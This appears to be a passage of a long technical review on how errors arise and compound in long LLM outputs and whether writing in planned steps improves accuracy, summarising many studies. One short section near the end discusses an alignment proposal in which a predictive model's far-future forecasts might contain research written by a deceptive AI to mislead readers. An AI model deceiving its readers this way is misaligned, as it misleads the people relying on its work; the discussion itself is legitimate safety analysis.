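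A model can also learn to leave out doubtful details wherever they appear, which can preserve later true claims that would be lost by cutting the text short. *Factuality on Demand* (2026) trained a model on texts from which the least certain details had been removed. At the strictest setting, 23.6% of its outputs contained only verified facts, compared with none from the other methods tested.

### Looking up more facts

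Retrieval, which gives the model text from an outside source, could in principle raise recall without lowering precision. Spataru and colleagues found little benefit when they let Llama 2 70B send questions to a separate question-answering model while it wrote. With one question per biography, precision was 43.9%, slightly below the 44.6% without any. With unlimited questions, precision was 54.4%, but the texts had only 19 claims on average, and stopping early gave precision about ten points higher at a similar length. Llama often sent unnecessary questions, failed to handle wrong answers and sometimes began writing about the lookup tool. These problems occurred in an older model with one example to learn from, so they are weak evidence of what retrieval can do in newer systems.

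A model can also run out of facts when it is given passages to draw on. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), a model answered 50 questions from the same retrieved passages at different lengths, and its one-sentence answers were more faithful to the passages than its detailed ones. A statistical adjustment for length reversed this result, but the prompts had set the length, so the adjustment removes the effect of length, which is what matters here.

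In *From Generation to Collaboration* (2026), several models rewrote doctors' replies to patients in a more empathetic tone. When the doctor's reply was under 200 characters, the rewrites contained 1.45 to 1.9 times as many facts as the original. Most models' precision was 12 to 23 points lower on short replies than on long ones, and Mistral's fell from 0.88 to 0.65. Gemini 2.5 Flash also added material to short replies, but its precision stayed between 0.90 and 0.95 at every length.

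## When early mistakes cause later ones

In the biographies, one false claim did little to cause another. Other tasks show a much stronger link, which can arise in two ways. A model may use a false statement as a premise, for example by deriving an age from a wrong birth year or inventing evidence for a wrong answer. The model's context may also contain so many mistakes that another one becomes the more likely continuation, even if the next step uses none of the earlier results.

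### Justifying a wrong answer

Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023), in *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, studied models that answer first and explain afterwards. They put three sets of 500 yes-or-no questions to ChatGPT and GPT-4, using greedy decoding:

- Is this number prime? Every number was a prime between 1,000 and 20,000, so the answer was always yes.
- Did any US senator represent a certain state and attend a certain college? The answer was always no.
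- Given 12 one-way flights among 14 cities, can a traveller get from one named city to another? The answer was always no.

GPT-4 began 95.67% of its responses with "yes" or "no", and ChatGPT began 98.40% that way. Neither model can test a number for factors or trace a route in the single step that produces the first token, so that token is partly a guess, and the explanation that follows has to fit it. GPT-4 answered that 10,733 is not prime because it equals 3 × 3,577, but that product is 10,731. Average accuracy was 39.87% for ChatGPT and 16.6% for GPT-4.

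Zhang and colleagues then asked the same model about each false claim in a new session, for instance whether 10,733 is divisible by 3. ChatGPT identified 67% of its false claims as false, and GPT-4 identified 87%. Missing knowledge doesn't explain these errors well, which the researchers call snowballed hallucinations, since the model usually rejects the same claim when there is no earlier answer to justify.

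The two percentages may be somewhat too high. The correct answer to a false claim is always "no", so a model that tends to say "no" would do well on this check regardless of what it knew. The questions were also chosen to provoke the problem, and a model that habitually gives one answer could score far below 50% on a set where every question has the same correct answer.

Raising the temperature to 0.6 or 0.9 made little difference, but having the models reason before answering reduced errors. When the prompt added "Let's think step by step", error rates were zero on the senator questions, at most 10% on the primes and at most 30% on the flights. About 95% of GPT-4's remaining wrong answers contained a snowballed claim, now within the reasoning. In one case ChatGPT listed three flights out of a city that had only two, then chose the invented one.

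### Building on a fact the model doesn't know

A model can also elaborate on a false statement when it hasn't learned the correct fact. In *From Architecture to Output*, Sadi, Tasin and Naeem (2026) gave three instruction-tuned models 200 questions each from SimpleQA, a set of short and mostly obscure factual questions. Of the 600 answers, 128 contained a wrong fact followed by at least one claim that built on it. After removing answers that hedged or refused, Sadi and colleagues replaced the first wrong fact in each of the remaining 111 and had the model continue from there.

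Replacing the wrong fact with the correct one reduced the share of answers with a later error from 92.5% to 48.1%. But replacing it with a different wrong fact helped about as much. On the 97 answers where the model continued in both cases, 45% had a later error after the correct fact and 39% after the new wrong one, a difference that could be due to chance. Unlike GPT-4 with the prime numbers, the models usually couldn't give the correct fact when asked for it on its own, getting only 2 of the 111 right.

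The drop probably overstates how much harm the first wrong fact did. Sadi and colleagues picked these answers because further claims followed from the mistake, and most of those claims were false. Almost any change to the wording might therefore have led to a better continuation. They acknowledge that the model may have made some of the later errors independently of the first.

### Models that reason before they answer

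Reasoning models write out their working before the answer, so they no longer have to start with "yes" or "no". That removes the condition behind most of the errors Zhang and colleagues found, but the working may still not determine the answer. *Committed Before Reasoning* (2026) tested one open-weight model on a question about getting to a car wash, which requires taking the car. In one run, the model wrote about walking speed, weather and effort, mentioned once where the car was parked, and recommended walking.

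Thinking showed no benefit once the token limit was raised from 1,024 to 4,096. With the higher limit and thinking turned on, the model settled on the wrong answer in 85% to 100% of runs, depending on the prompt. With the lower limit, the range was 45% to 95%, but 31 runs had hit the limit before giving any answer. This test used a single model and a trick question, so it is weak evidence of how often reasoning fails in general.

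### A running sum with planted mistakes

The experiments so far concern mistakes that later statements rely on. Sinha and colleagues tested whether mistakes also do harm when the model could do the next step correctly regardless of them. Their task requires no outside knowledge or planning. The prompt contains a dictionary that gives each of 100 five-letter words a whole number from −99 to 99. On each turn the model receives a word, looks up its number, adds it to the running total and reports the result. If "alarm" is 88 and "coach" is −31, the totals are 88 and then 57.

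They measured task accuracy, the share of runs with no mistake so far, and turn accuracy, the share of runs in which the latest addition is right given the previous total. If a model reports 67 instead of 57 and the next word is worth 10, a report of 77 counts as a correct turn, although the true total is 67. Turn accuracy therefore falls only when the model makes new errors, not when it carries forward a wrong total.

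All but the two smallest models were almost perfect on the first turn, but the task accuracy of the best one, Qwen3 32B, fell below 50% within 15 turns. A constant turn accuracy of 95.5% would produce the same drop, but turn accuracy declined during the runs. The models made almost no errors when they only looked up words or only added pairs of numbers. The errors came from doing both while keeping a running total.

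The decline could come from the growing length of the conversation or from the mistakes in it. To separate the two, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of errors, then measured turn accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than on the first turn even when the history had no errors, which suggests that length contributes. Accuracy fell further when a history of the same length contained more errors. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning.

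Larger models mostly overcame the problem of length. Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy fell as the share of planted errors rose. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the drop comes from the same ability that lets a model learn a task from examples in the prompt. A history of wrong sums is also a set of examples, and larger models are better at continuing a pattern.

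This is stronger causal evidence than the correlations between neighbouring claims in biographies, because the researchers chose the errors themselves. In a biography, a hard stretch of text can produce several errors in a row without any of them causing the others.

*Pigeonholing* (2026) found that putting wrong answers in the conversation made seven open-weight models less accurate on difficult multiple-choice science questions. The wrong answers were drawn at random from the available choices, and accuracy fell further as more turns contained them. When the models answered wrongly, they often repeated an answer they had been shown. They also became more confident after seeing answers in the conversation, even wrong ones.

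Evidence from practical tasks is less conclusive. Sinha and colleagues read records of failed runs by AI agents and judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA (questions that require tools), 33% on WebShop (online shopping) and 48% on ALFWorld (simulated household chores) resembled self-conditioning. They caution that it is hard to judge objectively which steps in such a run were correct. An agent may also keep repeating a failed search because it cannot generate a better alternative.

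### Thinking afresh and dropping old turns

Thinking before each answer removed self-conditioning in the Qwen3 models. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed level even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues offer two possible reasons. Reinforcement learning rewards these models for correct results rather than likely continuations, and the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model reasons anew at each turn. The reasoning did not refer to the earlier totals, so the models presumably added up the words again from the beginning, which they could do because all the words were still in the context.

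Other forms of extra work helped less. Gemma 3 models still self-conditioned when the prompt asked them to reason step by step. Telling them to recheck the previous total on every turn raised their accuracy early on, but the checks filled the context and accuracy later collapsed. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing from the same instruction and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes while rechecking.

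A simpler remedy was to remove old turns. In a test with Gemma 3 12B, a sliding window kept only the most recent turns in the context, and the smaller the window, the longer the model stayed accurate. This suits a running sum because each step depends only on the last total and the next word. The window can't correct a total that is already wrong, and it could remove text that a later step in another task depends on.

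Thinking also protects a model less from faulty text when the task calls for reading that text. Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Drag*, gave 11 reasoning models a set of problems with wrong draft solutions and told them to verify each draft before writing their own solution. The table shows accuracy on 13 problems from the 2025 AIME, a US mathematics contest, with 16 attempts at each problem.

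| Model | No draft | One wrong draft |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 94.2% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5 | 87.5% | 81.7% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 66.8% | 55.3% |
| Qwen3 32B | 54.8% | 31.3% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 51.9% | 18.8% |

The drops for GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro are small and did not appear in every contest. For the open-weight models, they are too large and too consistent across subjects to dismiss. Telling the models that the draft was wrong did not restore accuracy on most tests. In a puzzle where the model must combine four numbers to make 24, solutions written after a wrong draft were closer to it in structure than solutions written without a draft. Some models recovered when they identified the error themselves, but GPT-OSS-20B often failed even after correctly labelling the draft "incorrect".

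Qwen3 models' earlier mistakes affected their later work in the contest problems but not in the running sum. This is probably because the models could redo the sum without using their earlier totals, whereas the instruction to verify a draft forces a model to work through it.

### How fast errors could multiply

If mistakes breed mistakes, the error rate should grow, but how fast depends on what exactly does the damage. In the formula from *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?*, where every earlier step adds to the risk, the error rate starts at q and grows by a factor of 1 + c at each step:

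qₜ = q(1 + c)^(t−1)

The paper did not fit this formula to data. It lists reasons why real errors may behave differently: their effects may not simply add up, steps vary in difficulty, and distant text may lose influence. The formula also fails once it predicts a probability above 1.

The experiment with planted errors can't confirm this formula. At turn 100, a history with a larger share of errors also contains a larger number of them, so either could be causing the later errors. If the error rate is instead q plus b times the share of earlier steps that were wrong, it levels off at q/(1 − b) rather than growing without limit. The table compares the two assumptions for q = 1%, with c = 1% and b = 0.5 chosen for illustration.

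| Step | Number of errors matters | Share of errors matters |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 100 | 2.7% | 1.9% |
| 200 | 7.2% | 2.0% |
| 400 | 53% | 2.0% |

The two predictions are hard to tell apart up to step 100, but by step 400 one is a collapse and the other is a slightly worse but stable error rate. Planting the same share of errors in histories of different lengths would help to distinguish them, as long as the experiment also measured the effect of length in histories without errors.

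### Dependent steps and separate facts

When each step uses the result of the last, a single mistake can make every later step wrong, even if the model makes no others. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3 8B process a ledger of 400 records with thinking turned off. The model's tasks included numbering each record, and over 20 runs it made no counting error in 8,000 steps. Serval then raised one number in the model's earlier output by 10, shortly after step 100. In all 20 runs the model kept adding one correctly from the false number, so its count was still 10 too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each later message began with a reminder of the true count, the model returned to it within two steps in every run.

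Most claims in a biography, such as Harrison Ford's birth date and the list of his films, don't depend on each other in this way. A simple model shows how much dependence it takes to matter. Suppose each claim has a 5% chance of being wrong by itself. A fraction d of claims also build on the claim just before and are false whenever that one is. If eₜ is the chance that claim t is false, then

eₜ = 0.05 + 0.95 × d × eₜ₋₁

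| Share of claims that build on the one before | Error rate at claim 60 |
|---|---|
| None | 5% |
| 10% | 5.5% |
| 50% | 9.5% |
| 90% | 34% |
| All | 95% |

In this model, once the error rate has settled, the correlation between neighbouring claims is 0.95 × d. The correlation of about 0.1 in GPT-4o's biographies would mean that roughly one claim in ten builds on the last, which would raise the error rate only from 5% to 5.5%. The 0.21 measured for Qwen3 8B would raise it to about 6.3%. Both estimates are on the high side because they treat the whole correlation as inherited error.

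The weak effect in biographies and the strong one in calculations are therefore compatible. Other kinds of prose fall between the two. Many claims rest on earlier ones in a proof, a legal argument or an account of why a company failed, but few do in a list of a city's museums. Nearly all the claims in a biography can also depend on a single one. If the model confuses two people with the same name in the first sentence, most of what follows may be false. The test with falsified opening sentences did not cover this case or the effect of a context full of mistakes.

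### When longer reasoning helps

Reasoning also makes a model's output longer, and calculations can require that extra length. In the running-sum task, Sinha and colleagues also gave models many words at once and measured the longest list they could add up with at least 80% accuracy. Without written working, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't add up more than six words. With thinking, GPT-5 managed 2,176 and Claude 4 Sonnet 432. If small errors inevitably accumulated with every token, thousands of tokens of working should have made the answers worse.

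Early mistakes can cause later ones in models that have learned to write long reasoning without learning to do it well. In *Through the Valley*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained nine models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on long worked solutions to mathematics problems. After 8,000 examples, the share of responses in which the Qwen models reconsidered their work had risen from below 5% to about 75%, but accuracy had fallen. Gemma 3 1B fell to about a quarter of its original accuracy, and Qwen2.5 14B dropped from 50% to 45%. With more examples, outputs became shorter and more accurate. Qwen2.5 14B was well above its original accuracy after 16,000 examples, while the two weakest models never regained theirs, even after 220,000.

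Luo and colleagues attribute the fall to errors accumulating over longer outputs. They tested this on arithmetic problems with 5 to 15 operations, which require little knowledge or planning. After training on 8,000 examples, Qwen2.5 7B's average response grew from about 600 to 3,600 tokens and its accuracy dropped by 30%. This fits their explanation but doesn't establish it, because the training changed the model as well as the length of its answers. A poorly trained model might make more mistakes per step and also take more steps. A test of length alone would have to vary how much the same model reasons.

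Reasoning can also improve recall of simple facts, even though such questions leave little to work out. *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026) compared three models with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised accuracy, and the models found correct answers they had rarely or never produced without it, even in 100 attempts. Part of the gain came from extra computation, regardless of the text's content. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated to the same length, accuracy on a corrected set of SimpleQA questions was 26.2%, compared with 20.6% without reasoning. The benefit peaked at about 2,000 tokens of this filler and then declined.

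Most of the rest came from recalling related facts, which made the right answer easier to retrieve. Mistakes can spread in the same way, and reasoning that contained a false fact was more likely to end in a false answer. Selecting attempts without false facts from several attempts at the same question improved accuracy, so the link can't be due only to hard questions producing both kinds of error. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) also concludes that thinking mainly helps a model reach facts it has stored. In models trained to think, thinking recovered 40% to 65% of facts that the model had stored but couldn't recall directly, and only 5% to 15% of facts it had not stored.

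Once a model is reasoning, having it reason for longer seems to help little. Zhao, Hooi and Ng (2025), in *Test-Time Scaling in Reasoning Models Is Not Effective for Knowledge-Intensive Tasks Yet*, varied the amount of reasoning in 14 models without search access. Accuracy mostly stayed the same, while false answers often became more common. On SimpleQA, the share of questions that GPT-5 mini answered wrongly rose by more than 15 percentage points as its reasoning grew from 300 to 3,300 tokens.

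Much of this rise came from models answering questions they had declined when they reasoned less. For GPT-OSS-20B, such questions accounted for 95% of the new false answers on SimpleQA. In one example, its reasoning began with a guess that a researcher had received an award "maybe in 2005", added made-up supporting details and ended with "fairly sure". Zhao, Hooi and Ng see this as confirmation bias. It closely resembles snowballing, except that the made-up support comes before the model gives its answer.

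One piece of their evidence is weaker than it looks. They report that wrong answers first appeared 46% of the way through GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning at low effort and 17% at high effort, and conclude that the model settles on an answer earlier at high effort. But the high-effort reasoning was more than eight times as long, so by these averages the wrong answer first appeared after about three times as many tokens as at low effort.

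The effect of reasoning also depends on the type of question. *HalluWorld* (2026) tested models on descriptions of artificial worlds, where the correct answers are known. With extended thinking, Claude Opus 4.6 made fewer errors about what it could read directly from the description (1.7% instead of 3.7%) but more about causes and effects (25.2% instead of 20.1%). Claude Sonnet 4.6 showed the same pattern. The paper suggests that questions about causes require a model to imagine intermediate events, and that longer reasoning gives it more chances to imagine false ones.

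More reasoning can reduce or increase false answers, depending on whether the model has access to evidence. Zhao, Hooi and Ng tested GPT-5 mini on questions that call for extensive research, with and without a search tool. With the tool, more reasoning raised accuracy from 41.2% to 53.0% and cut false answers from 16.6% to 8.0%. Without it, using nearly 20 times as many reasoning tokens left accuracy unchanged and raised false answers by more than 10 percentage points.

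## Writing in short steps without checking them

If the number of requests is the only thing that changes, a long text requested in short pieces is just as likely to contain errors as one requested all at once. Splitting the text may seem likely to help because models tend to be more accurate in short texts.

### One long draw or ten short ones

Suppose a program asks a model for ten chunks in turn, and each request contains the original prompt and all the text so far. The model then chooses every token from the same probabilities as it would in one long answer, because the context before that token is the same. By the chain rule, the probability of a text made up of chunks c₁ to c₁₀ is

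P(c₁, …, c₁₀) = P(c₁) × P(c₂ | c₁) × … × P(c₁₀ | c₁, …, c₉)

This is the product of all the token probabilities, grouped into ten parts.

An example with two chunks shows the effect. Suppose the first chunk gives Marie Curie's birth year, and the model writes 1867 with probability 0.85 and 1868 with probability 0.15. The second gives her age when she shared the 1903 Nobel Prize. After 1867, the model writes 36 with probability 0.9 and 35 with probability 0.1. After 1868, it writes 35 with probability 0.8 and 36 with probability 0.2.

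| First chunk | Second chunk | Probability of the text |
|---|---|---|
| 1867 | 36 | 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765 |
| 1867 | 35 | 0.85 × 0.1 = 0.085 |
| 1868 | 35 | 0.15 × 0.8 = 0.12 |
| 1868 | 36 | 0.15 × 0.2 = 0.03 |

These probabilities are the same whether the model writes both sentences in one response or the program stops it after the first and then asks for the second. Either way, 76.5% of the texts are right on both points. The second request doesn't give the model another chance to get the year right, because the year is already in its context.

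The result also holds for greedy decoding, temperature sampling and nucleus sampling, which all choose one token at a time. It does not hold for beam search, which compares longer stretches of text before choosing one. Chat programs also rarely meet the conditions exactly. They mark the end of the model's turn after each chunk and add a message such as "continue", and a reasoning model may reason again before it writes more. Any of these changes can make the text better or worse. Writing in steps can therefore help, but only through something that changes between steps.

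### What can differ between steps

The most obvious difference is that each step can have its own instruction. A program can prompt for a person's childhood in one step and their career in the next, which moves the model to a new topic before it runs out of reliable facts about the old one. It can also prompt for the evidence before the answer, so that the model doesn't guess first and then justify the guess, as GPT-4 did with the prime numbers.

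The program can also limit how much the model writes about each topic, which addresses facts exhaustion too. GPT-4o was more accurate when it covered two topics briefly than when it covered one at length.

Leaving out some of the earlier text could reduce error propagation and self-conditioning, as the sliding window did in the running-sum task. The benefit should be small in biographies, where one false claim did little to cause another.

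If the program searches for sources before the model writes each section, the model can take details from them that it would otherwise have to recall or invent. Including only the sources relevant to that section also keeps unrelated material out of the context.

Finally, the program can stop when it has no more evidence or the model has nothing reliable to add. This prevents the model from making up claims late in the text, but it also leaves out any true claims that would have followed.

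None of these changes removes errors caused by random sampling, although a program could use a lower temperature for factual sections. Some of these changes don't need separate steps, because a single prompt can set out the topics, their order and their lengths. Separate steps matter most when a decision depends on what the model has already written, or when text has to be removed from its context.

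### Predicting the future in short steps

The same reasoning applies to a proposal from AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems do what people intend. In *Conditioning generative models with restrictions*, Adam Jermyn considers a model that predicts future observations of the world. A user could ask it what the AI Alignment Forum, a research website, will contain in five years, and so get research that people have not yet done. The further ahead the model predicts, the more likely it is that a deceptive AI exists by then and has written the "research" to mislead its readers.

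To get more than five years of work, one could show the model the first five years of predicted research as if it existed today, then ask for five more. Jermyn rejects this because if so much future research suddenly appeared, a powerful AI would almost certainly be involved.

If the research keeps its future dates, the chain rule implies that predicting years one to five and then years six to ten gives the same chance of a deceptive AI appearing as predicting all ten years at once. This is why the user would have to change the dates. New dates change the context, but the new context is hard to explain without a deceptive AI.

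Jermyn worries about recursion, where the model predicts people who are consulting the model, because its predictions could then become self-fulfilling. He doesn't object to using one answer to write the next question.

Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* opens with a fictional model called Requiem that makes excellent forecasts up to a month ahead. Its forecast for a more distant election looks more polished, but events soon diverge from it, even on intermediate questions that the model should have been able to answer. Asking such a model for one month at a time might help, because it forecasts well over that span. But a wrong forecast for the first month would become a premise for the second.

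### Planning first and writing in order

In practice, most stepwise systems begin with a plan. Bai, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *LongWriter*, built one called AgentWrite because the models of the time rarely wrote more than 2,000 words, even when asked for 10,000. It works in two stages:

1. The model divides the assignment into paragraphs and gives each one a main point and a target of 200 to 1,000 words.
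2. The model writes the paragraphs in order. Each request contains the assignment, the whole plan and all the text so far.

With this method, GPT-4o's longest outputs grew from about 2,000 words to about 20,000. Bai and colleagues also tried a parallel version, in which the model wrote each paragraph without seeing the others. The table shows scores out of 100 for the two groups of longer assignments. The length score is 100 when a text is the requested length and 0 when it is a third of that length or less.

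| Method | Length, 2,000–4,000 words | Quality | Length, 4,000–20,000 words | Quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in one pass | 65.5 | 93.0 | 5.6 | 85.3 |
| AgentWrite | 77.3 | 90.2 | 86.8 | 87.5 |
| AgentWrite, parallel | 79.2 | 85.6 | 87.3 | 80.9 |

AgentWrite made texts much longer with little change in their quality scores. These scores are weak evidence of factual accuracy because GPT-4o both wrote and graded the texts, and accuracy was only one of the six qualities it rated. The grading did not include checking individual claims against sources.

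Bai and colleagues traced the 2,000-word limit to training. When they fine-tuned a model on answers of at most 500, 1,000 or 2,000 words, its longest outputs were about 600, 900 and 1,800 words. They then used AgentWrite to produce 6,000 long texts, and models trained on these texts could write more than 10,000 words in one pass. Writing in steps had made up for a gap in training, and it is less necessary with newer models. In *Lost in Stories*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) asked many models for stories of 8,000 to 10,000 words. GPT-5 averaged 9,050 words, Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 8,929 and GPT-4o averaged 1,241.

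*LongEval* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) offers a more direct comparison. Nine models reconstructed scientific papers from short summaries of each section, either in one pass or section by section with the earlier sections in the context. Writing section by section raised GPT-4o's length score from 21 to 93 out of 100 and Qwen2.5 72B's from 58 to 98.

Writing by section had a mixed effect on repetition. Wu and colleagues conclude that writing in one pass produces more redundancy, but their scores show this for only four of the nine models. On their redundancy score, where higher appears to mean less repetition, GPT-4o fell from 82 to 66 when it wrote by section, while Qwen2.5 72B rose from 40 to 72. The sectioned texts were also much longer, which gave the models more chances to repeat themselves. Wu and colleagues did not measure factual precision.

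### Giving each section its own evidence

Systems that search for sources have a better chance of improving accuracy. *Assisting in Writing Wikipedia-like Articles From Scratch with Large Language Models* (Shao, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) introduced STORM, which researches a topic before writing about it. One model plays several writers with different interests, who question a simulated expert, which answers from web sources. The system turns these conversations into an outline, finds the most relevant sources for each section, writes all the sections in parallel and then removes repetition.

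Without the outline stage, the articles named 7.4% of the people, places and other entities in the corresponding Wikipedia articles, compared with 14.1% with it. This suggests that outlining improves factual recall, but the version without an outline also wrote the whole article at once from the conversations, so the outline may not explain all of the difference. Shao and colleagues write that removing the outline made every measure worse, but the automatic score for organisation was slightly higher without it (4.87 compared with 4.82 out of 5).

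A small language model classified 84.8% of STORM's sentences as supported by their citations. Most of the unsupported sentences contained faulty inferences or inaccurate paraphrases rather than completely made-up claims.

Experienced Wikipedia editors also compared 20 STORM articles with articles from a simpler system that made an outline, searched for each section title and wrote section by section. On a seven-point scale, they gave STORM a higher average for organisation (4.00 compared with 3.25) but about the same for verifiability (3.80 and 3.85). Some articles linked unrelated facts in ways that no source supported. Since both systems wrote in sections, this comparison tests STORM's research and planning, not the effect of writing in steps.

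The best evidence that the content of each step matters comes from WebWeaver, a research system by Li, Guan and colleagues (2025). Its planner alternates between searching for evidence and revising an outline, and it attaches the relevant evidence to each section. The writer then works through the sections one at a time, retrieving only the evidence for the current section. After writing a section, it removes that evidence from the context but keeps the text it has written.

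Li, Guan and colleagues compared this with a version that also wrote in several steps but had all the evidence in its context throughout. Both used Claude Sonnet 4.

| Measure | All evidence at every step | Evidence for the current section only |
|---|---|---|
| Citation accuracy | 86.73% | 93.37% |
| Insight | 42.72 | 50.02 |
| Readability | 43.82 | 49.79 |

Selecting the evidence halved the share of inaccurate citations, from 13.3% to 6.6%. Another model judged the results. An accurate citation means only that the source supports the claim, not that the claim is true. The method also depends on the model's ability to follow it. With Qwen3 30B as the writer, citation accuracy was only 25% until further training on examples of the procedure raised it to 85.9%.

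Later systems select evidence in similar ways. The planner in *RH-RAG* (2026) writes a separate search query for each section before the writing starts. In *VeriTrace* (2026), each planned point must be based on two to five pieces of evidence from its section, and a filter deletes any citation to other material. The filter doesn't check whether the cited passage supports the sentence.

*Deep Researcher with Sequential Plan Reflection and Candidates Crossover* (2026) describes a system that gathers evidence step by step but writes the final report in a single pass, to keep the tone consistent and connect findings from different lines of research.

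None of these comparisons counted false claims when the same model wrote texts of equal length from the same evidence, once in steps and once in one pass. The closest is the earlier test in which Llama summarised a long document in pieces, and the last fifth of the summary was better supported. But in that test too, the model was given less source text at a time.

### Committing to an early answer

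A model that works in steps may settle on an answer before it has all the information. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested this by dividing complete instructions into pieces and revealing at most one piece per turn. One problem begins with the question of how long Jay needs to get ready for a snowball fight. Later turns reveal that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and needs 60, and then that 2 melt every 15 minutes. A model that answers "three hours" before it learns about the melting has to change its answer to five.

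The study covered 15 models and six kinds of task, including programming, arithmetic and summarising documents, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. On average, models scored 39% lower when the instructions arrived in pieces than when they arrived at once. Listing all the pieces in a single message reduced scores by only about 5%, so the wording of the pieces explains little of the drop. Most of the drop came from inconsistency between attempts at the same task. A model's best attempts were only somewhat worse than when it got the instructions at once, but the gap between its best and worst attempts more than doubled.

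For two models, Laban and Hayashi also tried repeating the information. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the instructions | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, all at once | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| List of pieces, all at once | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per turn | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One piece per turn, earlier pieces repeated each time | 61.8 | 65.3 |
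| One piece per turn, then a final message with all pieces | 66.5 | 76.6 |

After the final message, GPT-4o had all the information it needed but still scored 14 points lower than when it received the same list in a new conversation. The main difference between the two cases was the earlier conversation, including the model's own premature answers. Laban and Hayashi found that models filled gaps with assumptions and then relied too much on their earlier attempts. The two reasoning models they tested, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, got worse by about as much as the others.

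Lowering the temperature reduced the gap between GPT-4o's best and worst attempts from 17.8 points to 2.8 when the model received complete instructions. But a gap of about 30 points remained when the instructions came in pieces, even with both the model and the simulated user at temperature 0.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) accept that performance drops, but in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* they attribute the drop to a gap between what users mean and what models understand, rather than to a lack of ability. Either explanation suggests that stepwise writing is safer when the model has the full assignment from the start, as in AgentWrite.

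A translation test supports this. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini received a German document two sentences at a time and translated everything they had seen so far. Neither did worse than with the whole document at once, probably because new sentences rarely change the translation of earlier ones. (The automatic score may also miss problems that span several sentences.)

An explanation of why a company failed is closer to the snowball problem. If the model attributes the failure to debt in the second section, then finds evidence of fraud when searching for the sixth, it has to revise its explanation or defend it. The models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may recover better.

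### Dropping or keeping the earlier text

A program that leaves earlier sections out of the prompt avoids passing on their mistakes, but it may produce sections that disagree. Suppose the model gives the right date for an event with probability 0.75 and one particular wrong date otherwise, and two sections both mention the event. The dates will differ 2 × 0.75 × 0.25 = 37.5% of the time if the model writes the sections separately, but never if the prompt for the second section includes the first and the model always repeats its date.

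| | Sections written separately | Second section repeats the first |
|---|---|---|
| Both dates right | 56.25% | 75% |
| One right, one wrong | 37.5% | 0% |
| Both dates wrong | 6.25% | 25% |
| Average share of dates that are right | 75% | 75% |

Factual precision is the same whether or not the model keeps the earlier text. Keeping it makes the whole document more likely to be right, but also more likely to repeat the same mistake throughout, which is harder for readers to notice than a contradiction.

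AgentWrite's parallel version leaves out the earlier text, which lowered its coherence score by about 6%. The ordinary version had all the previous text in its context but still sometimes restated earlier paragraphs or added unnecessary summaries.

Many systems therefore keep part of the text or a record of it. *Deep-Reporter* (2026) includes the end of the previous section in its writing prompt, which helps with the transition but can't prevent contradictions with text further back. *Scaling Long-Form Story Generation via Narrative State Tracking* (2026) describes a system that updates a structured record of the story after each chapter. Such a record takes up less of the context than the full text, but any mistake in it can affect every later chapter.

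In the *Lost in Stories* study, two systems that write in several steps, SuperWriter and DOME, had 0.67 and 1.03 detected contradictions per 10,000 words. GPT-5 had 0.11 when writing in one pass, although several other single-pass models did worse than both systems. The underlying models differ, so these figures can't show whether writing in steps helped. GPT-5's result does show that a strong model can write a long story in one pass with few detected contradictions.

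Keeping everything in the context can also cause problems. According to *Lost-in-the-Middle in Long-Text Generation* (2025), AgentWrite tends to neglect material in the middle of long inputs. The paper proposes retrieving the neglected passages and restating them at each writing step. The model's earlier messages may also be less useful than they seem. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) cites research in which a program could sometimes remove all of the model's messages from a conversation without making the replies worse.

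### Revision, padding and repeated reading

AgentWrite can't change a paragraph after writing it. Plain one-pass generation can't either, but stepwise systems also commit to an outline. If the evidence for a late section shows that the outline was wrong, the early sections already follow it. WebWeaver reduces this risk by revising its outline about twice on average before it writes anything. The story-writing system can edit earlier chapters with a separate tool. A program can also add a final revision of the whole text, but the model then has to read and judge a long document, which writing in steps was meant to avoid.

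Plans can also cause padding. AgentWrite sets a minimum of 200 words per paragraph. If the model has reliable facts for only 80, it must repeat itself, generalise or add details it is less likely to get right. A fixed quota can therefore bring back facts exhaustion within each section, even when the model has plenty of facts about the subject as a whole.

A better plan allows a section to be short or missing. In one example, the research system *Nomad* (2026) left out a chart that was in its outline because the collected material didn't contain enough explicit values to plot.

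The last cost is computation, because the model may have to read the prompt and the earlier text again at every step. With a prompt of p tokens and N chunks of c tokens each, it reads

N × p + c × N(N − 1)/2

tokens in total. For a 10,000-token text and a 1,000-token prompt, that comes to:

| Number of chunks | Tokens per chunk | Tokens read |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 55,000 |
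| 50 | 200 | 295,000 |

A server can avoid most of this work by storing its calculations from the previous step, as long as the new request begins with exactly the same text. Changing the instruction at the top or removing an earlier section forces the server to process everything after that point again.

Processing source material can take even more computation than processing the text itself. WebWeaver collected about 67,000 tokens of evidence per report and wrote each one in about 25 steps. Reading all the evidence at every step would take about 1.7 million tokens, so selecting evidence for each section can save computation as well as improve citations.

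## Checking and selecting between steps

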